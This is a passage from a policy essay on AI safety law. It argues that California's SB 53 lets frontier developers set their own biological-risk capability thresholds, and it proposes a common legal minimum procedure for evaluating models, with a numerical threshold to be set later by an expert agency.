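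Writing a precise biological threshold into law is also difficult because legislators debate in public, and the threshold might have to name the tasks that matter most to an attacker. SB 53 allows companies to redact details for public safety if they explain the type of redaction and keep the full text for five years, but a legislature has no comparable way to hide part of a statute.

Lawmakers also have no good numerical threshold to put into law yet, as Anterola and colleagues found for biology. A threshold set too low would burden medical research, while developers could cite one set too high to justify releasing a dangerous model.

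### The case for a common legal minimum

Under current American laws, a company is better off with a weak threshold than a strict one. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can avoid legal risk by using a vague phrase instead of a clear number. xAI dropped its specific thresholds before SB 53 became law, but the law now gives every large developer a reason to do the same. A minimum threshold for every developer would remove the advantage of choosing a weaker one.

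Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that if one company adopts a threshold that is weaker or harder to check, others come under pressure to follow, and each can still claim to meet similar safety commitments. They propose a minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring models, and any company could set a stricter threshold. Regulators could then compare two companies' findings directly, which they cannot do while the companies use different baselines.

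In SB 53, California's legislators found that companies' reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They standardised the list of topics but let companies set their own thresholds.

The objections to writing a test score into a statute are strong, but they apply much less to requiring a minimum procedure. A law could require every developer to use the same baseline, define test participants in the same way and file its decision rule with an outside body before testing. If a threshold changed while a model was being tested, the law could also require the developer to judge that model against the old wording. Anthropic would then probably have had to say whether Mythos 5 had crossed the earlier version of CB-2. Legislators could require all of this without knowing how much uplift is dangerous, and very little of it would help an attacker.

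An expert agency could add a number later and revise it as the evidence improves. California's law already sets up a similar process for its definitions of which models and companies it covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update them. AGORA's copy of the law does not assign the department this task for capability thresholds or the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to extend the department's role.

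A common minimum would also leave gaps if it applied only to the companies these laws cover now. A specialised biology model can be dangerous even when trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a model built for one narrow purpose may not count as general-purpose. The $500 million revenue test exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left that risk to be addressed in a later law.
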